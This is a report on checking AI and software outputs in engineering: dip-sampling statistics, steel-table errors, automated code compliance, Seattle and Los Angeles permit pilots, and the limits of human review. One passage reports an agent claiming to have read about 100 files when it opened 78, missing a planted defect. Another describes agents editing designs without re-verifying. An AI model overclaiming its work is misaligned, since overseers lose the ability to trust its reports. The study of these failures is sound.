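The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 clean samples the bound is 3/60, or 5%, so the firm can say "below 5%". That still allows for almost 600 wrong grades among the 12,000 roofs. To say "below 1%", the firm needs about 300 clean samples.

| Outputs in the sample | Upper bound if all are correct | Chance of missing every fault when 2% are wrong |
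|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

If 2% of the grades are wrong, which means 240 roofs, a surveyor who checks 60 has a 30% chance of finding no errors. Finding one wrong grade among the 60 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 7.7%. It would also give the surveyor a reason to look for the cause, which has probably led to wrong grades for other roofs.

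Batch size hardly affects how much a sample reveals about the fault rate, unless the sample is a large part of the batch. If 60 sampled roofs have no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is nearly the same for a batch of 12,000 as for a million. A firm that always checks 5% of its output will check 600 roofs in a batch of 12,000, which is more than it needs for most purposes, but only 10 in a batch of 200. Even if those 10 have no faults, the fault rate in the batch could still be about 25%.

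These figures hold only if the surveyor notices every fault in the sample and all the samples come from the same version of the system. If the surveyor misses one fault in five, 60 clean results support only the claim that the fault rate is below 6%. If a firm checks 20 roofs a month and the supplier changes the model every month, the firm can use only the first row of the table.

### Rare faults at unusual sites

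Suppose that 60 of the 12,000 roofs are old, brittle sheeting that won't bear a person's weight, and that the system grades half of them as safe to walk on. That makes 30 wrong grades, or 0.25% of the total. A random sample of 300 roofs has a 47% chance of including none of those 30. If the sample contains no wrong grades, the firm will correctly say that fewer than 1% of grades are wrong, but a roofer could still fall through one of the 30 roofs.

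The fault rate counts every error equally, even though grading a sound roof as slightly worn only leads to an unnecessary visit, while grading a brittle roof as safe can get someone killed. Severe errors are also likely to cluster at unusual sites, because the model was trained on few examples of them and may be outside its range of validity.

Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the outputs into groups before sampling and checking the dangerous groups more heavily. The firm could inspect all 60 brittle roofs, which would find all 30 dangerous grades, and use its other 240 checks on the rest. For the ordinary roofs, the upper bound after a clean sample would rise only from 1.0% to about 1.2%. Even if the firm inspected only ten of the brittle roofs, the chance of missing the problem would be below one in a thousand. RICS asks only that dip samples be random and regular, and random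 samples within each group should satisfy that.

The firm has to form the groups without relying on the system it is checking. If it uses the system to identify brittle roofs, any that the system misses will be grouped with the ordinary roofs, few of which are inspected. Building age, old survey records or a caretaker's memory would be better guides. The designers of the Sleipner platform made a similar mistake when they limited their manual checks to the places their software flagged as critical.

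Stratifying can't help with a danger that nobody has thought of. To find one, the firm needs some purely random samples from across the whole batch, and even those may miss it.

### Wrong steel data inside analysis software

An error in a widely used kind of software shows the limits of testing a tool. CROSS (2026) describes how a reporter found a steel section with wrong data in the database of a structural analysis program. These programs store a table of standard steel shapes. When an engineer picks a shape by name, the program looks up properties such as its area and bending stiffness.

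A common textbook test would miss a mistake in that table. The beam from the earlier test has a moment of 160 kilonewton-metres whatever steel it consists of, so the program would return the right answer even with absurd data. A test of how far the beam sags would reveal a wrong stiffness, because the sag is

5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where *w* is the load per metre, *L* the span, *E* the stiffness of steel as a material, and *I* the property that the program looks up for the shape. But a wrong area would pass that test as well and show up only in a test of a member under direct push or pull.

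Even the right kind of test finds the error only if it uses the faulty shape. If one entry in a table of 2,000 shapes is wrong, ten tests with different shapes have a 0.5% chance of including it. Comparing the whole table with the steelmaker's published figures makes more sense, and a short script can do it. On a small job, the engineer can look up only the dozen or so shapes in the design. The figures have to come from outside the program, because a hand calculation that copies the area from the screen will repeat the program's error.

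*Incorrect cross-sectional area of HSS columns in Robot CSA S16 implementation*, an anonymous post on Autodesk's forum, describes a similar case. The user compared the cross-sectional areas that Autodesk's Robot software gave for three square steel tubes with those in the Canadian steel manual. Robot gave 17,700 and 14,500 square millimetres for the two larger tubes, where the manual has 16,100 and 13,200. Both were about 10% too high, which makes a column look stronger than it is. The third tube matched at 5,480, so checking only that tube would have missed the error.

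The dispute was about the thickness of the steel. According to the user, the code uses a "design" wall thickness of 90% of the nominal one. An engineer who calculated the middle tube's area from its nominal dimensions, 254 millimetres square and 16 millimetres thick, would get about 15,200 square millimetres before allowing for the rounded corners. That is closer to the program's figure than to the correct one, so the check would have wrongly reassured the engineer. Someone replied on the forum that the program has two families of these shapes, and that the user should have picked the other for steel design. If so, the software was working as intended. The user found the problem because the columns in a building model did not match the firm's hand calculations.

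Known-answer tests work better when an error affects every job of a certain type. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1232 & 1170* includes a complaint that a popular package wrongly added imposed roof loads, such as people doing maintenance, to snow and wind loads. The European code says these need not be combined. The reporter also thought some safety factors were wrong. One test on an ordinary roof with all three loads would expose the first problem, and the reporter found it by validating the output. Including extra load is usually safe, but when wind lifts a roof, the calculation can rely on a load that may not be there to hold the roof down. The panel that comments on the reports warned designers to take care with the factors in this case.

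Someone who sees the work of many firms may also notice errors that each firm misses. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) describes how a building control officer spotted a recurring calculation error in 2016. The error came from a flaw in design software that nobody had caught before the designs were submitted for approval.

### When the tool is right and the model is wrong

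The CROSS panel considers software defects relatively rare and errors in using the software more likely. Lockhart (2026), in *Digital reflections*, describes a review of more than 900 CROSS reports, 43% of which involved digital processes. Calculation errors accounted for 22% of all reports, errors in building models for 13%, and incorrect monitoring methods for 8%. People choose what to report, so these percentages don't show how often such errors happen in practice. They also don't separate software defects from errors in using the software.

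A concrete slab in a large house, described in Building Engineer's *Cross Report*, shows why the difference matters. A blockwork wall stood on the slab and carried load from above, but the designers modelled it as a continuous concrete panel. A stiff panel can span between supports like a deep beam and take load off the slab beneath it, but a blockwork wall can't be relied on to do that. Modelling the wall as a row of separate columns would have been more realistic. The analysis greatly underestimated the load on the slab, and a contractor built the slab too weak.

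The program may have analysed a concrete panel correctly, so it could have passed every known-answer test. A supporter of risk-based checking can reply that a slab carrying a loaded wall deserves an independent review, however good the software is. The review would have a fair chance of catching the mistake if the reviewer started from the drawings, which show the wall as blockwork. A reviewer who just reran the designers' computer model would get the same weak slab design.

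## The view that software should test the constraints first

On this view, software should test every model output against all the limits that someone can write down before a person looks at it. For example, the building code specifies where smoke alarms must go and the drawings show where they are, so a program can compare the two for every room. An engineer with one day to review the design can then spend it on questions that no rule covers, such as whether a blockwork wall will really carry load the way the analysis assumes.

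Many ordinary mistakes break explicit limits. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, on a 2025 test of an automated plan checker, listed error rates of 44% for smoke alarms and 75% for the share of a lot that a house may cover, though the samples were small. Finding either problem does not require an engineer.

### From a written limit to a result

One rule requires a car parking bay to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) work through this example in *ARCHER* for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Their software reads a building information model, a three-dimensional model in which each element carries data such as its type and storey.

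An expert first writes down what the rule covers and what should happen in each case. In this version, bays on level 1 or above are exempt. A programmer or a language model then turns the text into code and links each condition to the data it needs, here the element's type, storey and dimensions. The software runs the code on every bay and returns one of five results for each.

| Result | When a bay gets it | What happens next |
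|---|---|---|
| Pass | It is at least 2.4 m by 4.8 m | Nothing |
| Fail | It is too narrow or too short | The designer changes the bay |
| Alert | Its type or storey name is invalid | The designer corrects the model |
| Manual check | Either side is 10 m or more, so it may not be a bay | A person decides |
| Not applicable | It is on level 1 or above | Nothing |

"Alert" and "manual check" are both ways of returning "cannot be determined". They differ in who has to act.

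Software can get even a bay's width wrong. A designer might enter 2.4 metres in the width field and later move a line, leaving the bay 2.3 metres wide. A program that reads the field will then pass a bay that a program measuring the outline would fail. If a column stands inside the bay, none of the four measuring methods that Anand and colleagues compare gives the correct clear width.

### How missing data becomes a pass

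Suppose a car park has 40 bays, but the model shows nine of them only as painted lines that don't enclose an area. The program measures the other 31 and finds none too narrow. If it passes every design in which it finds no violations, it will pass this car park, although nobody knows how wide nine of the bays are. It would also pass the car park if it couldn't measure any of the bays.

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes this failure in industrial monitoring software. An automatic gate had to approve each new version before release. Because one database hadn't been set up, the gate ran only six of its eight consistency checks and neither of its two checks for false alarms. The only outward sign was that it finished quickly. It found no violations among the checks that had run, so it kept approving versions for about two weeks.

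Jeon added a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks approval, and made the gate display how many checks had run and how many should have. The number that should have run has to come from the list of required checks, because if the parking program counted only the bays it had measured, it would report 31 out of 31 even if it had missed others.

The checker in *A Building as a Repository* (2026) does something similar for buildings. For one example house, it lists 13 of its 20 rules as "not evaluated" because the model contains no stairs and no ceiling heights. A checker should ideally separate these two reasons. A house without stairs can't break a stair rule, but every house has ceilings, so a house with no ceiling heights in its model could still break a height rule.

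The software also needs a way to combine results. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki, 2026) uses a strict order. Any violation makes the whole design fail. If there are no violations, any missing fact gives "missing information", and then any doubtful fact gives "uncertain". The design passes only if every required fact is present and satisfactory. The car park would get "missing information", or "fail" if one of the 31 measured bays turned out to be 2.3 metres wide.

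### Limits and preferences

The developer would prefer as many bays as possible, but the minimum width is a limit. An optimiser that treats both as preferences may trade one for the other. A row 60 metres long has room for 25 bays of 2.4 metres. Suppose the optimiser adds 1 point to a layout's score for each bay and deducts 0.3 points for each metre of missing width. Each bay beyond the 25th adds 1 point but also 2.4 metres of missing width, which deducts only 0.72 points. The optimiser will therefore keep adding bays even after they become too narrow for any car.

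A higher penalty would stop this, but someone would have to guess how high. It's safer to discard every layout with a bay under 2.4 metres and score only the rest. The opposite mistake is to enter the developer's wish for 26 bays as a limit, because then no layout can meet every limit and the software returns nothing.

*EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for designs that respect the limits. One language-model agent extracts the data and constraints from a problem, and another writes a mathematical model of it. A third rejects the mathematical model if it drops a mandatory constraint or alters the data. A solver then computes an answer, an evaluator assesses it, and a coordinator sends each error back to the agent that can fix it.

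The team tested this on 53 problems in areas such as scheduling, planning and control. A program checked each answer against the constraints, and human experts confirmed the result. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, an earlier system called DS-Agent produced numerical answers to 33 problems, but only three answers were feasible. EngiAgent produced 35 answers, of which 34 were feasible. It gave feasible answers to 27 problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 with DeepSeek-V3. These models are now old, so the gap between the methods matters more than the totals.

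With Gemini 2.5 Flash, DS-Agent found no feasible solution, yet its work averaged 6.6 out of 10 for modelling and reasoning, against 6.9 for EngiAgent. Reading the answers therefore wouldn't have revealed the gap in feasibility. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a well-written solution can score highly even if it breaks conservation of energy.

"Feasible" here means the answer satisfies the constraints in the problem statement. A limit that nobody entered has no effect on the design, as with Arup's optimiser.

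### Checking again after a change

A design that passed a check may fail it after an edit. Zhu, Tong and Ren (2026), in *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents*, tested whether language-model agents account for this. They gave the agents a simple gas-processing line with a valve whose outlet pressure was too low, in one case 3.0 megapascals against a target of 4.0.

The experiment used several separate checks. When an agent proposed a change, a legality checker determined whether it was valid and within range. A process simulator called DWSIM then calculated how the line would behave. The calculation converges when the simulator finds values that satisfy its equations, but the design can still be bad. For example, raising the valve to 3.5 megapascals might be legal and the calculation might converge, but the pressure would still miss the target of 4.0. Zhu and colleagues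 accepted a repair only if the calculation converged and the pressure met the target.

On 25 August 2026, they ran five of Alibaba's Qwen models three times on each of eight such cases with two versions of the instructions, for 120 runs per version. In both versions, the agents could see whether the design had changed since the last simulation. One version also told them to rerun the simulation after each change before making another.

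The agents re-verified the design after their first change in 94 of 120 runs with that instruction, but in only 32 without it. The largest model re-verified in 21 of 24 runs with the instruction and in none without it, while another model hardly ever re-verified in either case.

The figure of 94 mostly reflects the models' ability to follow instructions, because the prompt named the action the researchers were counting. The figure of 32 is more worrying, because agents that could see their evidence was out of date usually kept editing. Final success also fell, from 95 runs to 35, but some of the unconfirmed designs may have been sound, since a run counted as successful only if a fresh simulation confirmed it. The cases were artificial and all involved the same fault.

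The obvious remedy is to have the surrounding software rerun the checks after every change, whatever the agent decides. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

### What to leave to a language model

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises engineers to tell a language model not to perform calculations. The model may supply formulas, clause numbers and definitions, but a person should work through the process with the design code at hand. The Institution supports this partly with a June 2025 description by ChatGPT of its own weaknesses, which is weak and now dated evidence. Agents can now pass arithmetic to a conventional program. Keeping calculations out of the model's text still makes sense, because an engineer can inspect a program and rerun it to get the same answer.

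The Institution also opposes using a language model as an independent checker. For the more demanding categories of check on British roads and bridges, it says the checking engineer shouldn't use a tool built on the same model as the designer's tool, because both tools may miss the same things.

Anand and colleagues use language-model agents to write a program that then does the checking. Experts label the correct result for each element in an example building, and the agents revise the code for up to 30 rounds until it reproduces those labels. The team tested the programs on 270 other elements under ten rules. Programs written with GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts 97.6% of the time and cost an average of $4.59 per rule. Programs written with a smaller model running on a local machine agreed only 56% of the time.

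The scoring counts a bay that the program skipped as an error, which is right for this purpose. But the published figures use the best version of the code from each run, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. The cost also leaves out the experts' time.

Asking a language model directly whether a design complies has worked less well. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code. Most of the commercial models answered 80% to 90% of 400 multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt named Hong Kong. Grok-4's score fell from 90% to 84% when the prompt didn't name it.

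Local architects and fire engineers scored five sets of answers to open questions between about 57 and 65 out of 100 for accuracy. An answer that left out critical information got 60 and one with invented content got 30, so the scores aren't percentages of correct answers. The researchers left 32 of the 100 open questions out of the ratings because the experts disagreed so sharply over them. Newer models would probably score higher, but they wouldn't settle those disagreements.

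Drawings are even harder to check. Mushkani and colleagues used 160 tasks from *AEC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of construction documents in which some of the defects are planted. In 126 of the tasks, the documents didn't meet the requirement. Models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro often passed faulty documents despite the strict order for combining results. That order protects against facts known to be missing. In the defect-finding tasks, however, an empty list of defects counts as a pass, so a model that overlooks the defect passes the drawing. Asking a model the same question five times wasn't a reliable safeguard either, because the model could repeat its mistake.

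Language models also seem to be weak at returning the third result, that the evidence is insufficient. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), which concerns software design, found that models were worst at recognising this case and best at recognising compliance.

A firm also cannot rely on an agent's account of what it checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 reported that it had fully read about 100 files. It had opened only 78, and one of the other 22 contained the planted defect. The surrounding software should therefore log and count the completed checks.

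### Automated checks in permit offices

Seattle's test is the best measured of the official trials described here. The city's partner, CivCheck, uses AI to read application documents, then applies conventional rules to check what the AI has read. The test covered townhouses, single-family homes and similar small buildings.

CivCheck ran 34 checks for missing or incomplete documents on 29 past applications. City staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting them. CivCheck found 48 of these and missed seven that its checks should have caught. The other 35 were outside the scope of its checks. The city's headline figure of 87% excludes those 35, and CivCheck found 53% of all 90.

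For the second part, city reviewers compared their decisions with CivCheck's on 57 applications, using up to 67 checks of zoning, fire protection, room sizes, stairs and so on. The reviewers and CivCheck agreed on 91.7% of 1,262 results. In 6.4%, CivCheck passed something the reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9% it flagged something the reviewer accepted.

That makes about 81 missed corrections, or 1.4 per application. The percentages are also shares of all checks, most of which may have been easy passes. If 250 checks had needed a correction, CivCheck would have missed about a third of them.

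The time savings are estimates from a model, because no applicant used the tool during the test. The city estimated that the median time to get through the initial screening would fall from 54.5 days to 29, or to 8 if CivCheck could run every check that staff do. The later, more detailed plan review would shorten from 161 days to 146. These estimates assume that applicants fix every error the tool finds.

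The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) explains that coverage matters as much as accuracy, because a single remaining correction can trigger another review cycle of a month or more. The city recommended a live pilot that would only check whether applications are complete. Every application would still go through normal review.

Los Angeles has gone further with less published evidence. In July 2025, LA County launched a pilot with the company Archistar to speed up rebuilding after the Eaton and Palisades fires (LA County, 2025). Homeowners upload their drawings, wait up to ten business days for a report, and attach the final version to their permit application. The City of Los Angeles uses Archistar's tool in the same way, before the formal application.

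According to LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), the tool checks distances from the lot boundary and whether a like-for-like rebuild exceeds the old house's height or footprint by more than 10%. It also checks room sizes, ceiling heights, windows and alarms. It can't yet check structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. County planners still review the application.

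In the same presentation, Archistar claims that its tool can cut a 12-month permit process to less than two months, but gives no measured time saving or accuracy rate. The City of Los Angeles verifies the tool with Archistar, according to LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), so the testing isn't fully independent.

### Judgement and the green tick

In four of Seattle's applications, CivCheck flagged a missing topographic survey that staff had decided to waive. One site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. The screener asked the geotechnical team, who confirmed that the slopes didn't matter. Someone could add an exemption for basement work to the software, but the next applicant may have a different good reason to skip the survey.

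Anand and colleagues think that this problem is permanent. A rule may be meant to let people walk through a space unobstructed, but designers can model that space in endless ways, and any fixed set of measurements will be right for only some of them. They therefore treat "manual check" as a legitimate result that better code won't eliminate. Better code also won't help if the site records are wrong, because the software will approve a design that fits the records but not the actual site.

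A green tick can also lead people to think the software has checked more than it has. Seattle staff worried that applicants would think the checklist replaced the code, and that reviewers would look only at the items on it. CivCheck ran at most 67 compliance checks, while the city's codes contain thousands of requirements. Archistar says that some cities already allow approval without any human technical review, which makes the software's result decisive.

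One reply is that reviewing everything by hand is slow. The median small housing project in Seattle goes through 3.7 cycles of plan review, at about a month each. The rules were also ambiguous before anyone tried to automate them. While setting up CivCheck, staff sometimes struggled to define which projects needed which documents, and the city concluded that it had to make its requirements clearer. Clearer requirements would help applicants even if Seattle never bought the software.

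The office can replace the tick with a fuller summary, such as "58 of 67 checks passed, 9 could not be determined, structure and drainage not checked", so that a reviewer knows where to start. This works as long as few items are undetermined. Someone can measure nine parking bays with a tape, but a city that gets thousands of manual checks a week needs enough people to do them properly.

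## The view that human review is weak unless its capacity is measured

Nearly every rule on AI in engineering relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In North Carolina that person is the licensee; in a surveying firm, whoever writes the decision on reliability; and in Los Angeles County, the planner who reviews an application after the automated check. Some researchers and safety specialists ask how many mistakes this person catches. In experiments, professionals often accept wrong answers from software, sometimes on questions they had already answered correctly on their own. The reviewer may also have far more output to check than time allows.

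These critics want firms to keep human review but measure its capacity before relying on it. Firms would need to know how many outputs can be checked properly in a week and what share of errors the reviewers catch.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty tools appear to be under control.

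Suppose a road authority's councillors agree to let software choose which junctions get money only because the rules require an engineer to approve each choice. The engineer has a few minutes for each and approves nearly all of them, so in practice the software chooses the junctions. If a choice turns out badly, the vendor who sold the tool and the manager who set the workload can both point to the engineer's name on the approval.

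Green would regulate the institution instead of relying on the individual reviewer. Before the public reviewed the proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works.

His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is probably too strong for much of engineering. Many government algorithms predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and a reviewer can't calculate the answer independently, whereas an engineer can recalculate the load on a beam. But the argument about legitimacy still applies, because an engineer who could find an error but has no time to look will approve the same outputs as one who couldn't find it.

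### Putting a number on review

Samsami applies this criticism to construction and argues that human oversight fails wherever someone specifies it without setting its capacity. A firm should state its review capacity as a number, alongside the volume of output reviewers must cover, so that an auditor can test the ratio. According to Samsami, the best-known AI risk frameworks describe good governance but not how a firm decides how much it needs.

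ACEC's *Guidelines on the Use of AI by Design Professional Firms* (2024) give American engineering firms similar advice, but without a figure. They suggest keeping AI output small and simple enough for employees to review thoroughly.

The calculation is simple. Suppose a highway agency has a tool that recommends 400 road repairs a week. A proper check takes 25 minutes, because the reviewer has to look at the photographs, the last inspection and the records of buried pipes. The agency therefore needs

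400 × 25 = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours a week

One reviewer working 37.5 hours has 5.6 minutes for each of 400 recommendations, or could check 90 of them (22.5%) properly. Readers can't see this shortfall if an agency's procedures say only that "an engineer reviews all recommendations" instead of stating "90 full checks for 400 recommendations".

| Option | Review time a week | What the agency gives up |
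|---|---|---|
| Employ more reviewers | 167 hours, so five people | Four more salaries |
| Have the tool produce only 90 recommendations | 37.5 hours | The other 310 recommendations |
| Check a random 90 of the 400 | 37.5 hours | Any check on the other 310 |
| Use the tool only to choose sites for inspection, with a 5-minute check | 33 hours | Automated repair recommendations |

Sampling is the easiest option to introduce. But even if all 90 sampled recommendations are right, as many as 11 of the other 310 could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be tolerable if a wrong recommendation wastes asphalt, but not if it sends an excavator towards a gas main. If the tool is used only to choose sites, a short check is defensible because an inspector will visit each site before anyone digs.

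The 25 minutes is an average, and difficult sites can take much longer. If 40 of the 400 sites need two hours each, the total rises from 167 hours to 230. A reviewer also can't concentrate for all 37.5 hours of a working week, so the real capacity is lower than 90 sites a week.

How much review a tool needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each system produced 400 outputs a week and each review took 25 minutes, review would take 65 hours a week for the first and 49 for the second.

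An auditor can check the agency's stated capacity against the software's log. If one person approved all 400 recommendations in three hours, each approval took an average of 27 seconds.

### Why reviewers accept wrong output

Even a reviewer with enough time may miss errors because of automation bias. This bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the software didn't flag it. A bridge inspector makes an error of commission by deleting a note about a crack because the software classed it as a stain. The inspector makes an error of omission by overlooking a thirteenth crack because the software marked only 12.

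Checking an answer takes more effort than accepting it, which usually takes one click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A 25-minute check of a road repair is much more work than most such experiments involve.

Time pressure can weaken review further. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone, then repeated the task with AI at least two weeks later, with a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Under the time limit, these errors were larger but no more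 frequent, and the experts relied more on the AI.

A long record of correct output can also make reviewers careless. If 2 of the agency's 400 recommendations are wrong each week, a reviewer who checks 90 will see a wrong one about every two weeks. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a review of the problem for nuclear safety work, Stein (2026) warns that users of a reliable system can learn that checking is usually unnecessary. The worst failures may therefore come well after the tool has passed its acceptance tests. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulators is limited because few of them use such tools at scale yet.

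Researchers often blame fluent language as well, arguing that a confident, well-organised paragraph looks more reliable than a bare number, even when both come from the same faulty calculation. This explanation is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

### Experiments with working professionals

Most of the best experiments have involved doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered, among other things, how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians,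 the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

Physicians given error-free suggestions scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. That figure averages all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. The model is old, which matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A bigger weakness is that no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the misled physicians would have done better with no suggestions.

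A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI might have reached it independently, because people and models can find the same cases hard. A firm therefore can't measure automation bias just by counting how often its reviewers agree with a wrong answer.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, avoided this problem by changing only the stated source of a score. They asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to regrade a piece of student work that came with a score of 5 out of 10. In one version, a list beside the work marked four of the five answers as correct, so the fair grade was plainly 8. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others read that an AI system had.

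The teachers who thought a colleague had given the score ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average. In the researchers' regression, the AI label increased that distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Most of the error therefore also occurred with a human label, so an engineer checking a colleague's figure may need some of the same precautions.

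Older experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday work.

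### What is known about site work

In the experiment closest to site work, *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024), people did a simulated drone inspection of a bridge with no AI and with AI that was 80% accurate. Vigilance and how people moved their eyes over the images could affect performance in both conditions. This may help in designing a better screen, but an agency deciding how much human review it needs has to know how many defects its inspectors miss.

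*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* found that AI support improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload in a simulated industrial control room. However, operators might become less aware of what was happening in the plant if they came to depend on the system's guidance.

Automation bias is probably weaker among engineers on real jobs than in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The other four all used experts on tasks that suited their jobs. Where experts doing realistic work did show bias, the evidence was much weaker.

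*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, supports the same conclusion. Researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had AI assistance from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the AI's output. But the comparison doesn't show how they would respond to a serious AI error.

So an engineering firm has no published error rate it can simply adopt for its own reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar problem across the whole field, where most studies are either conceptual or use artificial tasks. A supporter of measured review would take this as a reason for the firm to test its own staff.

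### Making reviewers think first

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. An engineer would look at the photographs and write "resurface, not urgent" before opening the recommendation. If the tool proposes closing the lane, the engineer has to explain a disagreement that might not have arisen if they had seen the recommendation first.

*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that this can reduce overreliance. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which found steep drops in performance when AI predictions were wrong, calls the evidence preliminary. The method also takes longer. If it lengthens each check from 25 minutes to 40, the agency's reviewer can do 56 a week instead of 90. Stein would reserve it for findings that matter to safety, which seems sensible given the extra time.

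Requiring explanations from the tool has a worse record. *From model failure to system harm* describes a 2023 experiment with 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Stein reports that when the biased model's output included an explanation, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

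Another remedy is to require reviewers to explain their decisions, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely having to follow a procedure didn't have the same effect. Written reasons might create that feeling of accountability, but reviewers might also have a language model write them.

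Warning reviewers about errors takes little effort but seems to help less. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes, yet the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed suggestions. In the experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who received a warning about errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others, but the two groups gave similar estimates of the error rate.

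A warning about a particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 physicians, again with errors planted in three of six suggestions. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion. The colour came from the average rating given by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

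That is a useful gain, but the interval is wide, and the light is a model output. If all three models missed an error, a green light could make the reviewer more confident in a wrong answer. A firm would have to test how often this happens in its own work.

A clearer display may save reviewers time without helping them find more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found an AI agent's errors faster when the screen showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A firm might reasonably use the time saved to check more outputs, but it shouldn't treat its staff's greater confidence as evidence of better checking.

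### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Stein recommends periodic blind tests, in which someone inserts known errors into the output and counts how many the reviewers find. This measures the review itself, which accuracy tests of the software can't do. A fall in the detection rate may be an early sign that reviewers have become careless.

Suppose the highway agency plants 20 wrong recommendations over a month, and its reviewer finds nine of them. The estimated detection rate is 45%. If the reviewer also found six genuine errors among the outputs checked in that time, the agency can estimate that those outputs contained

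6 / 0.45 ≈ 13 genuine errors

About seven of them got past the reviewer. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 planted errors, and the true detection rate could be between about 23% and 68%.

The estimate is also reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A manager who plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to verify the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors overall, 29% when the rating was wrong by two points and 55% when it was wrong by four. The experts also disputed 10% of the correct ratings.

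At 25 minutes each, reviewing 20 planted errors takes more than eight hours of the reviewer's month. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the recommendations go to a crew, because the crew could dig up a road for any that are left in.

### When reviewers lose the skill to check

A reviewer who passes such a test this year may fail it in three years, because people lose skills they don't use. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for small growths in live video of the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to highlight possible growths but still did some examinations without it.

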